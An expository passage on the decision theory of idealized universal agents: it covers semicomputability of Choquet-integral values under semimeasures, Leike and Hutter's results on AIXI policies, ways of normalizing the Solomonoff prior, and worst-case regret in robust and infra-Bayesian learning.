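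Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral is lower semicomputable if u is continuous, lower semicomputable and nonnegative, and the semimeasure that the policy and environment produce is lower semicomputable. By compactness, if every continuation of x has utility above some threshold, an algorithm can confirm this after checking finitely many strings, so it can approximate m(x) from below. The value of the best policy is also lower semicomputable, because an algorithm can approximate the values of more and more policies in parallel and keep the highest lower bound found so far.

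This doesn't make the best policy computable. To choose between two actions, an agent must compare their values, and lower bounds alone never show that one value is smaller than another. Leike and Hutter had already proved that AIXI's value is limit computable if rewards are never negative, and that for any given margin, some limit-computable policy comes within that margin of the best. Finding an exactly optimal action is harder because it is difficult to detect when two actions have equal values. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their result doesn't directly improve on this.

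Leike and Hutter also proved that no computable policy is optimal under AIXI's prior. For any computable policy, there is a computable environment that simulates it, pays nothing as long as the agent does what the policy would do, and pays 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it. Because this environment is computable, it has positive prior weight. An optimal agent that followed the policy would learn to expect almost no reward from continuing. But the environment would fit everything the agent had seen, so departing from the policy would have an expected value of at least the environment's prior weight, and the policy therefore can't be optimal.

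Conditioning on an observed history h means dividing by ν(h), and a lower bound on ν(h) gives an upper bound on the quotient. The conditional value is therefore often not lower semicomputable, even when the original value is. But the agent can compare policies by their undivided values on the histories that begin with h, because the divisor is the same for every policy it can still follow. A policy that was best at the start remains best after every history that had positive probability under it.

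### Is pessimism justified?

Wyeth and Hutter doubt the worst-case approach, writing that treating semimeasures as imprecise probabilities doesn't by itself justify pessimism about what the agent doesn't know. If half the probability is lost at the start, for example, the compatible measures give f every expected utility from 1/4 to 3/4. An agent using the Hurwicz criterion could choose any number in this range. Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking instead for a philosophically justified normalization.

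There is more than one way to normalize, and different ways can give different expected utilities. Suppose the first bit is fair. After a 0, the sequence continues with fair bits forever. After a 1, it stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise continues with fair bits forever. Solomonoff's normalization gives a sequence of independent fair bits, so f has expected utility 1/2. If we instead discard all finite sequences and divide the remaining probabilities by their total, the first bit is 1 with probability 1/3, and f has expected utility 5/12.

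The second answer is below even the Choquet integral, which is 7/16, or about 0.438. Discarding the finite sequences reduces the probability that the first bit is 1 from 1/2 to 1/3, although the agent was ignorant only about what follows that 1. Solomonoff's normalization never reduces the probability of a string, so it always produces one of the compatible measures. It also predicts just as well as the original prior, according to Leike and Hutter.

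However, a normalized universal prior is only limit computable, not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg asks why we shouldn't then use a mixture of all limit-computable measures. If we drop computability requirements altogether, a mixture of all computable measures is simpler and has no missing probability. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device for getting a universal prior that an algorithm can approximate from below. On that view, the missing probability doesn't represent any belief, so it shouldn't be read as either death or ignorance.

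Pessimism is better motivated when the hypotheses deliberately include ignorance. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study agents whose hypotheses assign a closed convex set of probability distributions to each action. In one of their examples, a household robot can describe its own movements fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it can describe people's behaviour only with a set of distributions. A hypothesis is true if the actual distribution always lies in its set, so the agent doesn't need a complete model of a world far more complex than itself.

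These sets can express more than a semimeasure can. Suppose an agent knows only that the first two bits are equal. It can represent this with the set of all measures that give probability 1 to 00 and 11 together. Each of the four two-bit strings has probability zero under some measure in this set. A semimeasure that gives each string at most its lowest probability in the set must therefore give all four strings zero, and the measures compatible with it include some that give probability 1 to 01.

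Appel and Kosoy evaluate an action by its worst-case expected reward. An agent that knows a hypothesis and chooses the best action by this standard is guaranteed some expected reward per round. A learning agent's regret is the total of this guaranteed reward over all rounds minus the agent's own expected total in the least favourable environment that fits the hypothesis. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.6. If the regret after n rounds grows no faster than √n, the shortfall per round tends to zero, so the agent's long-run average is at least 0.6. If several hypotheses are true, this holds for the one with the highest guarantee. Appel and Kosoy prove bounds of this kind, up to logarithmic factors, for robust versions of two standard learning problems, but their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

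An agent may have probabilities for some hypotheses but not others. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Kosoy and Appel, the agent averages where it has probabilities and takes the worst case where it has none. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a first, small implementation for problems with finitely many outcomes. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent keeps a record of the value it would have obtained in them, which ordinary conditioning would discard. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it judged best at the start. In an environment with unknown probabilities, the agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents.
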